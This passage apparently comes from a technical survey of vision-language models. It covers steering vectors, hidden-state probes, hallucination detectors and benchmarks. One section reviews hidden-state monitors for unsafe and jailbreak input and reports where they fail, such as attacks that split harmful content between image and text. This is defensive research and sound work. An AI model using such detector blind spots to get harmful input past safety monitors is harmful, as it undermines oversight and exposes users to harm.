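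Gan and colleagues then applied the same layers and strengths to five other datasets. Mean shift raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, the sparse autoencoder by 6.0, the probe by 3.9 and prompting by 1.0. Much of the gain came from CLEVR, a counting dataset of simple computer-generated shapes, where mean shift raised Idefics3's accuracy from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without CLEVR, the average gain from mean shift is roughly 4.5 points. Unsteered, Idefics3 scored higher on the harder Super-CLEVR (66.5%) than on CLEVR, so something other than poor counting, such as the form of its answers, may have lowered its CLEVR score. On another dataset, What'sUp-B, all three vectors slightly lowered the accuracy of the smaller PaliGemma 2.

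Prompting hardly helped here, unlike in AxBench, perhaps because the model already attempts to count carefully without being told to. The searches were also unequal, covering 96 combinations of layer and strength for each vector but only 30 candidate prompts.

The main comparison does not include a random direction as a control. This matters because the attribute vector also improved performance on spatial relations. Gan and colleagues suggest that the vector helps the model identify the relevant objects, but the effect could also be less specific. The method requires a VLM with a text-only backbone.

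### Directions from simulated driving scenes

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* builds its contrasts entirely from images. The researchers used the driving simulator CARLA to render street scenes that differ in only one respect. They varied the presence and number of pedestrians or traffic barrels, left and right positions, and the direction a pedestrian or bicycle faces. They then trained probes on six VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters, two of which are versions of the same model.

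For each image, they averaged the hidden states of the image tokens and joined the result to the hidden state of the last token. Some entries of these vectors vary far more than others, so the researchers standardised them before training: they subtracted each entry's mean μ and divided by its standard deviation σ. The probe's score is therefore

score = w·((h − μ)/σ) + b = (w/σ)·h + constant

In the second form, the probe's direction in the model's original hidden states is w/σ, with each weight divided by the standard deviation of its entry. If w = (1, 1) and σ = (10, 0.5), the direction is (0.1, 2), which the researchers then scale to length 1. For an edit of a given size, this direction raises the probe's score the most. Moving along w in the standardised space would instead correspond to moving along σw, or (10, 0.5), in the original space.

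The half of the vector learned from the image tokens steers image tokens, and the other half steers the last token. To test them, the researchers asked each model to briefly describe 50 images per category and tried five steering strengths on each image.

Removing a pedestrian from the description succeeded in 94% to 100% of valid cases, and changing the side of the road a pedestrian walked on succeeded in 88% to 100%. Changing one pedestrian to two worked in 74% to 98% of cases in five of the six models. In the sixth, DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, it worked in 3 of 38 cases, although a probe could read the number of pedestrians well. The orientation directions did not have the expected effect, and probes for orientation also performed poorly.

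The way these rates were calculated favors the method. A case counted as a success if any of the five strengths worked, and the researchers dropped cases in which the original description did not mention the concept. They also report no control with random directions. A success required the rest of the description to stay accurate, yet in one published example, removing a pedestrian from the description also changed a stop sign into a yield sign.

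The probes transferred well from the simulator to real photographs, detecting a nearby pedestrian with 82% to 98% accuracy on 168 street images. A concept may also have no direction until partway through the network. For example, probes on the encoder's averaged tokens could barely detect which of a truck's indicators was on. Within one or two middle layers of the language model, probe accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90%, on a scale where 0 is guessing. The encoder had kept the information in the arrangement of the tokens, and the language model turned it into a direction.

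### Naming the concept in a visual hidden state

A separate probe for every concept requires a great many labels. De Senneville and colleagues avoid this with Decoder-as-a-Probe, which derives directions from the VLM's own way of answering a question. Suppose the question is which word best describes the colour of an object. The method averages the image tokens that cover the object into one vector, m, and calculates how fast the final hidden state changes with each entry of m. These rates form a matrix J, the Jacobian, which the researchers average over a few images. The score of a word t is then approximately

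score(t) = w(t)·J(m − m₀)

where w(t) is the model's vocabulary vector for the word and m₀ is the average of m over the images used to calculate J. The word with the highest score names the colour. Without a further restriction, the method also returned words such as "taxi", so the researchers consider only the 200 words that the model finds most plausible as answers to the question.

The same matrix provides directions for steering. To change yellow to pink, they add a multiple of

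Jᵀ(w(pink) − w(yellow))

to the tokens that cover the object. The superscript T means that the matrix runs in reverse, from words back to image tokens. Because w exists for every word in the vocabulary, this works even if none of the images used to calculate J showed anything pink.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, with 16 images for each of four colours, Decoder-as-a-Probe identified the right colour in 72.5% of cases, compared with 55.0% for a trained probe. The probe was better at naming objects, at 86.8% against 78.7%. With so few examples, a probe tends to pick up the most prominent information in the image tokens, which is the object's identity. The difference was larger in steering. When the edit vector was as long as the average object token's vector, the model named the target colour in 83.5% of cases with Decoder-as-a-Probe and 26.0% with the probe. Even with 256 images per colour, the probe reached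 only 57.0%. For colours absent from the images used to calculate J, Decoder-as-a-Probe succeeded in 25.2% of cases.

The researchers also measured side effects, after adjusting each method's strength so that it succeeded 40% of the time. In tests of 570 attributes, steering with Decoder-as-a-Probe changed the name the model gave the object in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the probe. The linear approximation is only a rough description of the model's output, though. Its top word matched the model's answer in about a third of open questions about the attributes used for estimation.

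*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the nonlinear computation that this approximation leaves out. It runs the hidden state of one image token through the remaining layers and blocks attention to all other tokens, so the output words can depend only on that hidden state. It also gradually weakens the updates in the last fifth of the network, because late layers tend to shift hidden states towards predicting the next word.

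One comparison of iLens with other methods for reading hidden states measured how often the name of a shape, colour, object, attribute or relation appeared among the top ten words, averaged over all layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens succeeded in 54.7% of cases. The best alternative, Patchscopes, which inserts the hidden state into another prompt and lets the model continue, succeeded in 25.1%. The logit lens, which applies the model's output step directly to the hidden state, succeeded in 21.1%. The right word first appeared after 31% of the layers on average with iLens, compared with 56% with Patchscopes.

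Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest that early image tokens may represent concepts in a form unlike words, which later layers can still translate. This does not establish that an early layer has a linear direction for the concept, because the later layers may do much of the processing that makes the concept identifiable. The hidden state also passes through those layers in isolation, which does not happen in normal use.

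To edit a concept, iLens calculates the gradient g of the word's log-odds, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other words. It then changes the hidden state by

Δh = g × (target log-odds − current log-odds)/‖g‖²

with a tiny constant added to the denominator for stability. A target probability of 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. If the current value is −2 and the gradient has length 3, the edit has length 6.6/3 = 2.2. To replace a concept, the method first lowers the old word towards 1% and then raises the new one towards 99%. On pictures of single shapes, these edits shifted the models' outputs more than edits based on the other lenses in nearly every comparison. Each edit is specific to one hidden state, however, so iLens does not produce a fixed direction that an operator could store and reuse.

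### Where text and image representations align

A text direction can act on image tokens only if the model represents the concept similarly in both. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) found that, inside a VLM, images lie closer to their own captions than to captions of other images. Text and images also differ in ways unrelated to any concept, and these differences can hide a concept they share. Suppose "dog" is (5, 0, 1) as a word and (0, 5, 1) as an image, while the average word is (5, 0, 0) and the average image is (0, 5, 0). The two dog vectors have a cosine of 1/26, or 0.04. After subtracting each average, both become (0, 0, 1) and their cosine is 1. In models that map text and images into one space, Dhimoïla et al. (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, found that features specific to text or to images fully explain the gap between the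 two. Removing these features closed the gap without harming performance.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) made images from text vectors and found that text and images align much earlier in VLMs than the middle and late layers reported in previous work. The text vector for a word such as "Jupiter" was its hidden state at one layer of Gemma 3 4B minus the average over 100 other words. Starting from a plain grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the image tokens at that layer, measured relative to those of the grey image, pointed in the same direction as the text vector. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. GPT-5 had no part in making the image, so a correct answer suggests that the text vector contained visual information.

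Wybitul and colleagues tried more than 100 concepts at seven layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. The method failed for famous people and nationalities at almost every layer, but these failures prove little, because the optimisation may not have found a suitable image. GPT-5 also received the category as a hint, and without it only animals were reliably recognisable. Many of the images contained written words describing the concept, though the researchers did not count how many, so some of the alignment may be between a word and a picture of that word.

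Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 of Gemma in nearly every category that had worked at earlier layers. In a separate test on the middle layers, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were closer to images of random noise than to photographs of either fruit. InternVL 3 8B showed no such drop, so the best layers for a text direction depend on the model.

The early alignment is less surprising given that an image token at layer 1 of a VLM's language model has already passed through most or all of a vision encoder. It therefore corresponds to a late stage of vision. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared separately trained vision and language models and found that even early language layers could predict later vision layers, although those vision layers aligned best with later language layers. Early vision layers matched no language layer well.

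Deng and colleagues studied the layers at which directions from images have an effect, but did not test directions from text. They injected the vectors into six VLMs, one layer at a time, and recorded how often the model then mentioned the concept. At the best layer, the average success rate was 75% for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice. Object vectors worked at only a few layers, while vectors for abstract concepts had weaker effects across more layers. In Gemma 3, emotion vectors had their greatest effect in the middle layers and abstract concept vectors in the late layers, but the pattern differed between model families.

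The vectors came from the last token, where information from the image and the prompt has already been combined. They may therefore show when a concept is ready to be put into words, which can be later than when the image tokens represent it. For example, adding a vector for the auxiliary lines that help solve geometry problems made words such as "parallel" more likely, but not words such as "connect", and barely improved the models' ability to solve the problems.

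### When can a text direction stand in for a visual one?

In the most direct comparison, de Senneville and colleagues found that a text direction used without translation could be good enough for reading an image but nearly useless for writing to it. One of their baselines, the embedding lens, uses the language model's input vector for a word. These vectors identified the right colour out of four in 51.7% of cases, about twice the rate of guessing, but steering image tokens along them produced the target colour in only 6.8%. Decoder-as-a-Probe also starts from word vectors but passes them through J, which translates them into changes that matter at the image tokens. Its steering success rate was more than ten times as high.

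Gan and colleagues took a vector for "red" from layer 20 of the backbone and applied it successfully to the image tokens at layer 20 of the VLM, whereas the embedding lens works at the input. Transfer may depend partly on matching the layer, but one colour is little evidence, and text directions have failed at image tokens in other work. The gains that Gan and colleagues report on spatial relations suggest that editing the question's tokens is safer, since text vectors are closer to the model's usual activations there.

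How well a text direction works on images also depends on the concept. The evidence of alignment is strongest for animals and colours, which have both a common name and a typical appearance. A pedestrian's orientation is easy to describe in words, but the small VLMs in the driving study had no clear visual direction for a text vector to match. Text directions for refusal need re-centring before they suit inputs with images, and they can fail to transfer between models. Gan and colleagues left a comparison with directions taken from the VLM itself to future work. Until such comparisons exist for more concepts, a text direction is a reasonable first attempt when paired images are unavailable, provided that it is tested on images alongside a random vector of the same size.

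## How well does reading hidden states detect hallucination and unsafe input?

A detector can raise a warning before, during or after generation. Before the model generates any text, the system can still decline the question or pass it to a stronger model, but there is no specific error yet. When the model names an object, the system can stop a false word before the rest of the caption builds on it. After the model has answered, the most evidence is available, but the system can only correct or withhold the answer.

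### Before the answer begins

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states from the prefill predict hallucination. Eight open VLMs with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters answered 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. Two thirds of the questions were yes-or-no. GPT-4 labelled each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with a reference answer. Its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators in 97% of 200 sampled cases. On average, the models hallucinated in about one in ten answers.

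The researchers trained separate probes on three vectors: the average output of the vision encoder, the hidden state of the last image token, and the hidden state of the last token of the question. With hidden states from the final layer, the average AUROC was 0.69 for both the encoder output and the image token, and 0.87 for the question token. The question-token probe scored 0.90 to 0.93 in seven models but only 0.61 in Apple's FastVLM-7B, where the image-token probe scored 0.70. Detection usually improved in deeper layers. In Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC at the question token rose from 0.72 at the first layer to 0.92 halfway through and 0.93 at the end.

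The question token has an advantage partly because image tokens come first in most VLMs, so their hidden states can't depend on the question. A probe on the image tokens can learn which images tend to cause errors, but not whether a particular question about an image will cause one.

The probes are small networks with three hidden layers that can combine many directions, so the results do not show that a single direction predicts hallucination. Kogilathota and colleagues tested them on a random fifth of the same collection. Since some kinds of question produce far more hallucinations than others, a probe can do well partly by detecting the kind of question. This does not fully explain the results, because the AUROC was still 0.86 among questions about attributes such as colour. But among questions about time and video, where the models hallucinated in 47% of cases, it was 0.46, slightly worse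 than guessing.

### At the word that names an object

In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) check the objects in a caption with a simple method they call self-asking. They pause the caption when it first names an object, show the model only the image and ask whether the object is there. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the probability of "yes" separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. The models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of hallucinated objects. They answered "yes" for the rest, often as confidently as for real objects, so no threshold on the answer could separate these hallucinations from real objects.

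CLOSE therefore adds a linear scorer that reads the hidden state at the first token of the object's name. Instead of labels, Wang and Lai train it with four signals that tend to differ between real and hallucinated objects:

- Image dependence is how much the hidden state changes when a plain grey image replaces the photograph. A small change suggests that the word did not come from the image.
- Novelty is the distance from the ten most similar object mentions in other captions.
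- Visual drift is how far the text's hidden states have moved away from the main directions of the image tokens since the caption began.
- Hesitation is the spread of probability over possible next words at a late layer, just before the object's name.

The method ranks all mentions on each signal and adds up the ranks. It labels the riskiest 12.5% as hallucinated and the safest 50% as real, leaves out the rest, and trains the scorer on these provisional labels. It then repeats the training ten times, using the scorer's rankings to improve the labels. In most cases, 100 to 200 unlabelled images are enough to start. At the best layers, the scorer achieved 90% to 94% of the performance of a linear probe trained on real labels.

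The final risk combines the two sources by rank:

risk = 0.7 × R(1 − p) + 0.3 × R(s)

Here p is the probability of "yes", s is the scorer's output, and R converts a value to its rank among earlier mentions, from 0 for the safest to 1 for the riskiest. Suppose the model gives "yes" the same probability for a cup and a table, so both have a self-asking rank of 0.6. If the scorer ranks the cup at 0.9 and the table at 0.2, their risks are 0.69 and 0.48, and a threshold can now separate them. The results table gives the AUROC of each part on COCO, a set of photographs with labelled objects, and on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark.

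| Model and images | Hidden states | Self-asking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The scorer is the weaker detector in every row, but adding it to self-asking improves detection because the two methods make different mistakes. Among objects that the models said were present, the scorer placed 68% to 82% of the hallucinated ones in the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with 17% to 29% of the real ones. The mistakes probably differ because self-asking leaves out the caption. The answer depends on whether the object seems to be in the image, while the hidden state at the mention also reflects how the model arrived at the word. If a photograph shows a kitchen without a cup, the model might say there is one because kitchens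 usually have them. The hidden state at "cup" in the caption might still show that the word depended little on the photograph. However, including the caption in the question lowered the AUROC of self-asking by 0.006 to 0.027.

Adding hidden states to self-asking brings a modest practical gain. With the same share of mentions refused, it changed between 4.5% and 10.6% of decisions. Across four models, it missed 22 fewer hallucinations on COCO and 8 fewer on AMBER, though the AMBER difference was not statistically significant. When CLOSE refuses an object, it deletes the text back to that point, bans the word and lets the model continue. Refusing the riskiest 20% of mentions in Qwen3-VL-8B reduced hallucinated objects on 500 COCO images from 313 to 67, but also lost 47 of the 1,212 real objects. Self-asking alone left 84 hallucinated objects and lost 58 real ones. These counts exclude 127 objects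 in the original captions that the standard scoring script wrongly marked as hallucinations, for example by counting the colour orange as a fruit.

Both the scorer and the labelled probe worked best at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6, or roughly layers 13 to 19 of the 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wang and Lai connect this with earlier findings that information about objects passes from the image to the text tokens mainly in the middle layers. Before those layers, the hidden state at a word contains little evidence from the image. In later layers, the hidden state increasingly serves to predict the next word, which Kogilathota and colleagues suggest may compress other information. The best depth can be later for other tokens. In HALP, readings at the end of the question were often best at three quarters of the depth or later.

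### The position of a word as a baseline

VLMs hallucinate more towards the end of a caption, so a detector can look accurate just by tracking how much text the model has written. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors with a baseline that uses only the position of the object's name. Five of the detectors use hidden states or attention, and two use only output probabilities. On captions that six VLMs wrote for 5,000 COCO images, the baseline, calculated as position divided by caption length, had an average AUROC of 0.805. The best detector, which sums a word's attention to the image tokens, had 0.813. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the baseline beat all seven detectors. Internal signals did better on newer models, scoring 0.79 against the baseline's 0.74 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.80 against 0.73 on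 a small Gemma 4 model.

To test whether the detectors rely on position, the researchers deleted the sentences before an object and measured the change in its score. They then replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removed their content but kept the object late in the caption. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone accounted for 93% and 98% of the change in the two attention-based detectors, and about 67% and 20% in two detectors that compare hidden states by cosine similarity. The attention-based detectors also worked almost as well when a blank image replaced the photograph, so they hardly used the image's content.

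This weakness matters when the order of a description changes. Asking LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first moved hallucinations towards the start of the caption, and the attention-based detectors fell to near chance. Visual drift is probably the signal in CLOSE most exposed to this problem, because the influence of the image fades as a caption grows. Internal signals still add some information beyond position. When Chen and colleagues combined position with all seven detectors, the AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 0.83 to 0.89.

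### How many warnings are right?

Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model names 10,000 objects and 2% of them, or 200, are not in the image. A detector that catches 90% of the false mentions and flags 5% of the true ones gives these results:

- false mentions flagged: 0.90 × 200 = 180
- true mentions flagged: 0.05 × 9,800 = 490
- flags in total: 180 + 490 = 670

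Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or 27%. Deleting every flagged object would remove almost three real objects for each false one. If 20% of the objects were false, the same detector would produce 1,800 correct flags and 400 wrong ones, so 82% would be right. A detector therefore becomes less useful as the model it monitors improves, unless its false alarm rate also falls.

A measure that reflects this problem is F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught:

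F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed errors)

In the example with a false share of 2%, F1 is 360/(360 + 490 + 20), or 41%. The AUROC would be about 0.93 if the detector's ROC curve were two straight lines meeting at this one threshold.

### After the answer

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a real example of this difference in *HalluWord*. They collected 9,000 answers from six VLMs to 1,500 questions about images and labelled each word as hallucinated or not. About 8.5% were hallucinated. When they transferred a probe from LLaVA-1.5-7B to the other five models, AUROC averaged 0.91 but F1 averaged only 49%.

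The benchmark also compares simple directions with larger classifiers. Shi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, and all the probes in the table read the middle layer of the model that wrote the answer. The prompted models receive the image, question and answer, then list the wrong words. The last column is an average over five of the six VLMs.

| Detector | F1 on LLaVA-1.5-7B | F1 on GLM-4.6V-Flash | Average F1 |
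|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 57.8% | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Linear probe | 68.0% | 50.5% | 56.0% |
| Probe that also reads neighbouring tokens | 68.7% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Prompted Qwen3.8-27B | 68.0% | 47.3% | 57.6% |
| Prompted GPT-6.1-sol | 78.7% | 63.3% | 70.5% |

A linear probe is also a single direction, so the large gap between the first two rows comes from how the direction was found. The difference in means ignores how much hidden states vary for other reasons, whereas training can give less weight to noisy entries. Hallucinated words also include numbers, colours, object names and other words, so their average is probably less informative than the average for one clear concept. In AxBench, where each concept was a definite subject, the two methods were almost equally accurate. Larger classifiers scored less than two points higher than the linear probe.

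GPT-6.1-sol's lead may be inflated, because the model helped produce the labels. But Gemini-3.8-Flash, which had no part in the labelling, still reached 69.4%. Shi and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's average F1 to 70.1%, close to both models, by training it on labelled words. A strong external model therefore detects errors better than a probe on the model that made them, though it must process both the image and the answer again.

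A shared task on hallucinated passages in four languages gave a closer result. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Qwen3-VL models that read other models' answers, and compared them with five VLMs that marked the errors directly. The best probe matched the individual VLMs on the overlap between marked and true passages (0.38 on English, against 0.37 for the best VLM), but scored slightly below the best VLM on how well scores tracked agreement among human annotators (0.41 against 0.43). A committee of all five VLMs scored 0.39 and 0.46 on the two measures, and adding the probes did not improve it. The probes need one pass through a model instead of five. The paper leaves open whether they detect hallucination or only features of the wording. The human labels are also uncertain, since only one of three annotators had marked most of the hallucinated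 text.

### Answers that do not use the image

Comparing an answer with a reference answer cannot show whether the model used the image. VLMs often answer questions about an image confidently, and sometimes correctly, when they receive no image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) call this mirage behaviour and look for signs of it in hidden states when the image is present. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and as using the image if the model without the image replied that it could not see one.

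A probe could learn these labels from the topic of the question. To control for this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image and meaning where one wording led to a mirage and the other did not. They averaged hidden states over the finished answer or the image tokens and trained linear probes on a small Ovis model and Qwen3-VL-32B. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets, where guessing scores 50%. The baseline is a simple classifier that uses only the words of the answer.

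| Benchmark | Ovis, probe | Ovis, words only | Qwen, probe | Qwen, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, radiology images | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, university subjects | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA, medical reasoning | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The signal is clearest for radiology and slight in some other cases. When the researchers trained on all labelled answers instead of matched pairs, the words alone usually predicted the label better than a linear probe on the residual stream did, so the pairing was necessary. On VQA-RAD, a probe on the difference between hidden states with and without the image reached 97% accuracy for Ovis and 96% for Qwen. But this probe requires a second run. The labels also come from comparing runs with and without the image, so some of the accuracy may reflect how the researchers defined them.

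Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two sources. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms internal representations of an image that isn't there and answers from those. To measure how much the text helps, they calculated

PHI = log p(correct answer given the question) − log p(correct answer given "What is the answer?")

In Ovis, the average was 1.20 for MMMU-Pro and 0.30 for MedXpertQA but −0.41 for VQA-RAD, where the question made the correct answer less probable. Mirages on VQA-RAD are therefore harder to explain by clues in the text, which fits the proposal. However, the probes were no more accurate on the other two benchmarks when the questions were limited to those that people would need the image to answer. The researchers regard the two sources as a hypothesis because they did not test whether changing the directions changes the behaviour.

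### New models and new data

Different models represent the same concept in different coordinates, so a probe trained on one normally fails on another. HalluWord transfers a probe using a linear map between the two models' hidden states. To fit the map, Shi and colleagues ran the same answers through both models and matched the hidden states word by word, which required no labels for the new model. On the four models for which they also trained a similar probe directly, the transferred probe averaged 49.5% F1 and the direct one 55.1%. Transfer therefore saves most of the labelling with a moderate loss in F1, but the questions came from the same five datasets throughout.

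Changing the data can matter more. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) tests an attention-based detector on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The detector had an AUROC of 0.87 when trained on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, and tested on questions from another image collection, Pascal VOC. It had an AUROC of 0.75 when trained on the Pascal VOC questions and tested on POPE. *VIB-Probe* (2026), which presents another attention-based method, also tests transfer from POPE to other test sets.

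### Unsafe input

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may represent signs of danger even when an attack gets it to comply. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, look for these signs before generation, using the model's own vocabulary instead of a trained probe. They collected 20 tokens linked to refusal or danger, including "sorry", "illegal", "harmful" and "unfortunately". At each layer, they apply the logit lens to the hidden state h of the last prompt token, which gives a list z with one score per vocabulary token. The reading is the cosine between z and a list r that contains 1 for each of the 20 tokens and 0 for all others:

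F = z·r/(‖z‖‖r‖)

Suppose the vocabulary has four words and the first two are "sorry" and "illegal", so r = (1, 1, 0, 0). A request with scores z = (2, 1, 2, 0) has a reading of 3/(3 × 1.41), or 0.71, and one with scores (0, 1, 2, 2) has a reading of 0.24. Each score is the dot product of h with a word's vocabulary vector, so z·r equals h·(w(sorry) + w(illegal)). Apart from the division by length, HiddenDetect therefore reads a single direction, the sum of the chosen words' vocabulary vectors.

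The method then adds up the readings over a range of layers. To choose the range, the researchers compared six unsafe prompts with six safe ones and found the layers where the readings differed more than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, these were layers 16 to 29. On harmful requests written inside images, the AUROC was 0.83 with the selected layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50 with only the remaining layers.

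Detecting unsafe input from hidden states gave an average AUROC of 0.92 for LLaVA, 0.90 for CogVLM and 0.83 for Qwen-VL across two sets of text prompts and two sets of prompts with images. The best competing detector in the main comparison, which uses gradients, scored 0.80, 0.78 and 0.72. The tests with images may be too easy, because the harmful images came from collections of rendered text or generated pictures, while the harmless ones came from MM-Vet, a test of general ability. A detector could use this difference in appearance to tell the two groups apart.

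HiddenDetect was much less consistent in a later test with other attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.87 on LLaVA, 0.94 on CogVLM and 0.68 on Qwen2.5-VL. On an attack that splits harmful content between image and text, its AUROC was 0.45 on LLaVA and 0.34 on Qwen2.5-VL. A value below 0.5 means HiddenDetect tended to rate the attacks as safer than harmless requests.

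Liang and colleagues replace the fixed word list with a linear probe at each layer, trained on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe requests. A separate network learns to reconstruct the probes' outputs across the layers for safe requests, and a large reconstruction error is treated as a warning. Neither the probes nor this network are trained on attacks, yet the AUROC was above 0.999 for all five attacks on all three models. This is strong evidence that the hidden states contain information the fixed direction misses. But the safe and unsafe training requests came from different datasets, so the probes may also have learned differences in style. The method still needs to be tested on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

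In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (November 2026) applied the HiddenDetect reading to images in which the depicted situation, not the wording of the question, implies a harmful goal. They compared 75 such tasks with other forms of harmful input in Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-8B. Across the layers, the scenes resembled explicit harmful requests with a related image more than they resembled the other attacks. In the last third of the layers, though, the average reading for scenes was lower in all three models. The difference was statistically significant in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 but not in LLaVA. A threshold set for explicit requests could therefore miss more of the scenes.

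The readings also depended on what the model had already written. After Qwen3-VL had written eight tokens of its natural answer, the reading was lower for scenes than for images with adversarial pixel changes. When both answers began with the same fixed text, the difference disappeared or slightly reversed. Comparisons during generation can thus reflect the wording of the answer as well as the danger of the input. Wu, Cheng and colleagues note that the word list mixes refusal with risk, so a high reading does not mean the model is likely to refuse. They tested only harmful conditions, so they did not show how well the reading would separate dangerous scenes from ordinary ones.

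None of these studies reports a deployed system that monitors hidden states on image input. Kogilathota and colleagues propose using their probes to decline risky questions or send them to a stronger model, and they found that each reading takes 10 to 15 milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues describe HiddenDetect as a way to flag prompts, and they leave correcting the response to future work. Companies may run such monitors without disclosing it. The published accuracy figures come from benchmarks, where harmful requests and hallucinations are usually far more common than in ordinary use.

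## Does steering reduce hallucinated objects without damaging the answer?

Steering reduces the number of objects that VLMs invent in captions, sometimes by more than half on standard benchmarks. Part of this reduction can come from shorter captions, and some steering vectors make the model worse at other tasks, but the usual scores may not show either problem.

### How CHAIR and POPE count errors

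CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) compares the objects in a caption with the labels of a COCO photograph. It covers only the 80 kinds of object that COCO labels and ignores wrong colours, numbers and actions. It has two versions:

CHAIR-S = captions with at least one false object / all captions

CHAIR-I = false objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

Suppose one caption mentions a dog, a frisbee, a car and a bench, but the photograph has no bench. A second caption correctly mentions a cat and a couch. One of the two captions contains a false object, so CHAIR-S is 50%. One of the six mentioned objects is false, so CHAIR-I is 17%. Many studies also report recall, the share of labelled objects that the captions mention.

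A shorter caption usually names fewer objects, so it is less likely to include a false one. If each object independently has a 5% chance of being false, a caption with ten objects has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of containing at least one false object. With five objects, the chance is about 23%. CHAIR-S therefore falls even though the model is no more accurate. CHAIR-I can fall too, because VLMs hallucinate more towards the end of a caption, so stopping early removes a larger share of the false objects than of the correct ones.

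POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) avoids this problem by using yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a bench in the image?" Its three sets of 3,000 questions differ in how absent objects are chosen. The random set uses any absent object, the popular set uses those that are common in COCO, and the adversarial set uses those that often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 50%, and one that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 67%. Because many models give one answer too often, a vector that merely makes the other answer more likely can raise the score.

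Neither benchmark tests whether the model can still read a sign or solve a problem. To test this, some studies use MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions on recognition, reading text, knowledge, writing, spatial awareness and mathematics. A language model grades the answers.

### Visual and Textual Intervention

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) first added mild noise to images and found that about 15% of the vision encoder's output features changed a lot, even though the images' content stayed the same. Noise alone increased hallucination. Averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image reduced it, and using more copies reduced it further. However, averaging loses detail and requires a separate run of the encoder for each copy.

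Their method, Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), tries to get the benefit of averaging from a fixed vector. It computes one set of vectors for the vision encoder and another for the language model, using the same 50 examples:

1. For the visual vectors, hide random patches of each image in 50 different ways. At every layer and token position of the encoder, average the hidden states over the masked copies and subtract the hidden state for the intact image.
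2. For the textual vectors, pair each image with a faithful caption and a hallucinated one. Run the model on both and subtract the hidden state for the hallucinated caption from the one for the faithful caption, at the last token of every layer.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the main direction of each set of differences across the 50 examples. This is meant to remove what is specific to single images.

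At inference time, the method adds the visual vectors, scaled by a strength α, at every layer and token of the vision encoder. It adds the textual vectors, scaled by a strength β, at every layer of the language model.

The visual vector points from the intact image towards the average of its masked copies. The idea is that averaging cancels errors caused by particular patches. Liu and colleagues say the masks cover a few patches, but their appendix lists a mask ratio of 0.99.

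Each hallucinated caption is a new description that includes some of the objects GPT-3.5 suggested as often occurring with those in the faithful caption. In the published example, the new caption adds a water bottle to a scene on a train or bus, but it is also little more than half as long as the original and worded differently throughout. The textual vector can therefore contain differences in length and style as well as in truthfulness.

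The table shows the original results on 500 COCO images. Length is the average number of words.

| Model and vectors | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 51.0% | 15.2% | 75.2% | 102.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, visual | 43.2% | 12.7% | 78.6% | 93.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, textual | 41.0% | 12.9% | 78.3% | 92.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, both | 35.8% | 11.1% | 76.8% | 93.8 |
| InstructBLIP, none | 54.0% | 18.1% | 71.1% | 115.3 |
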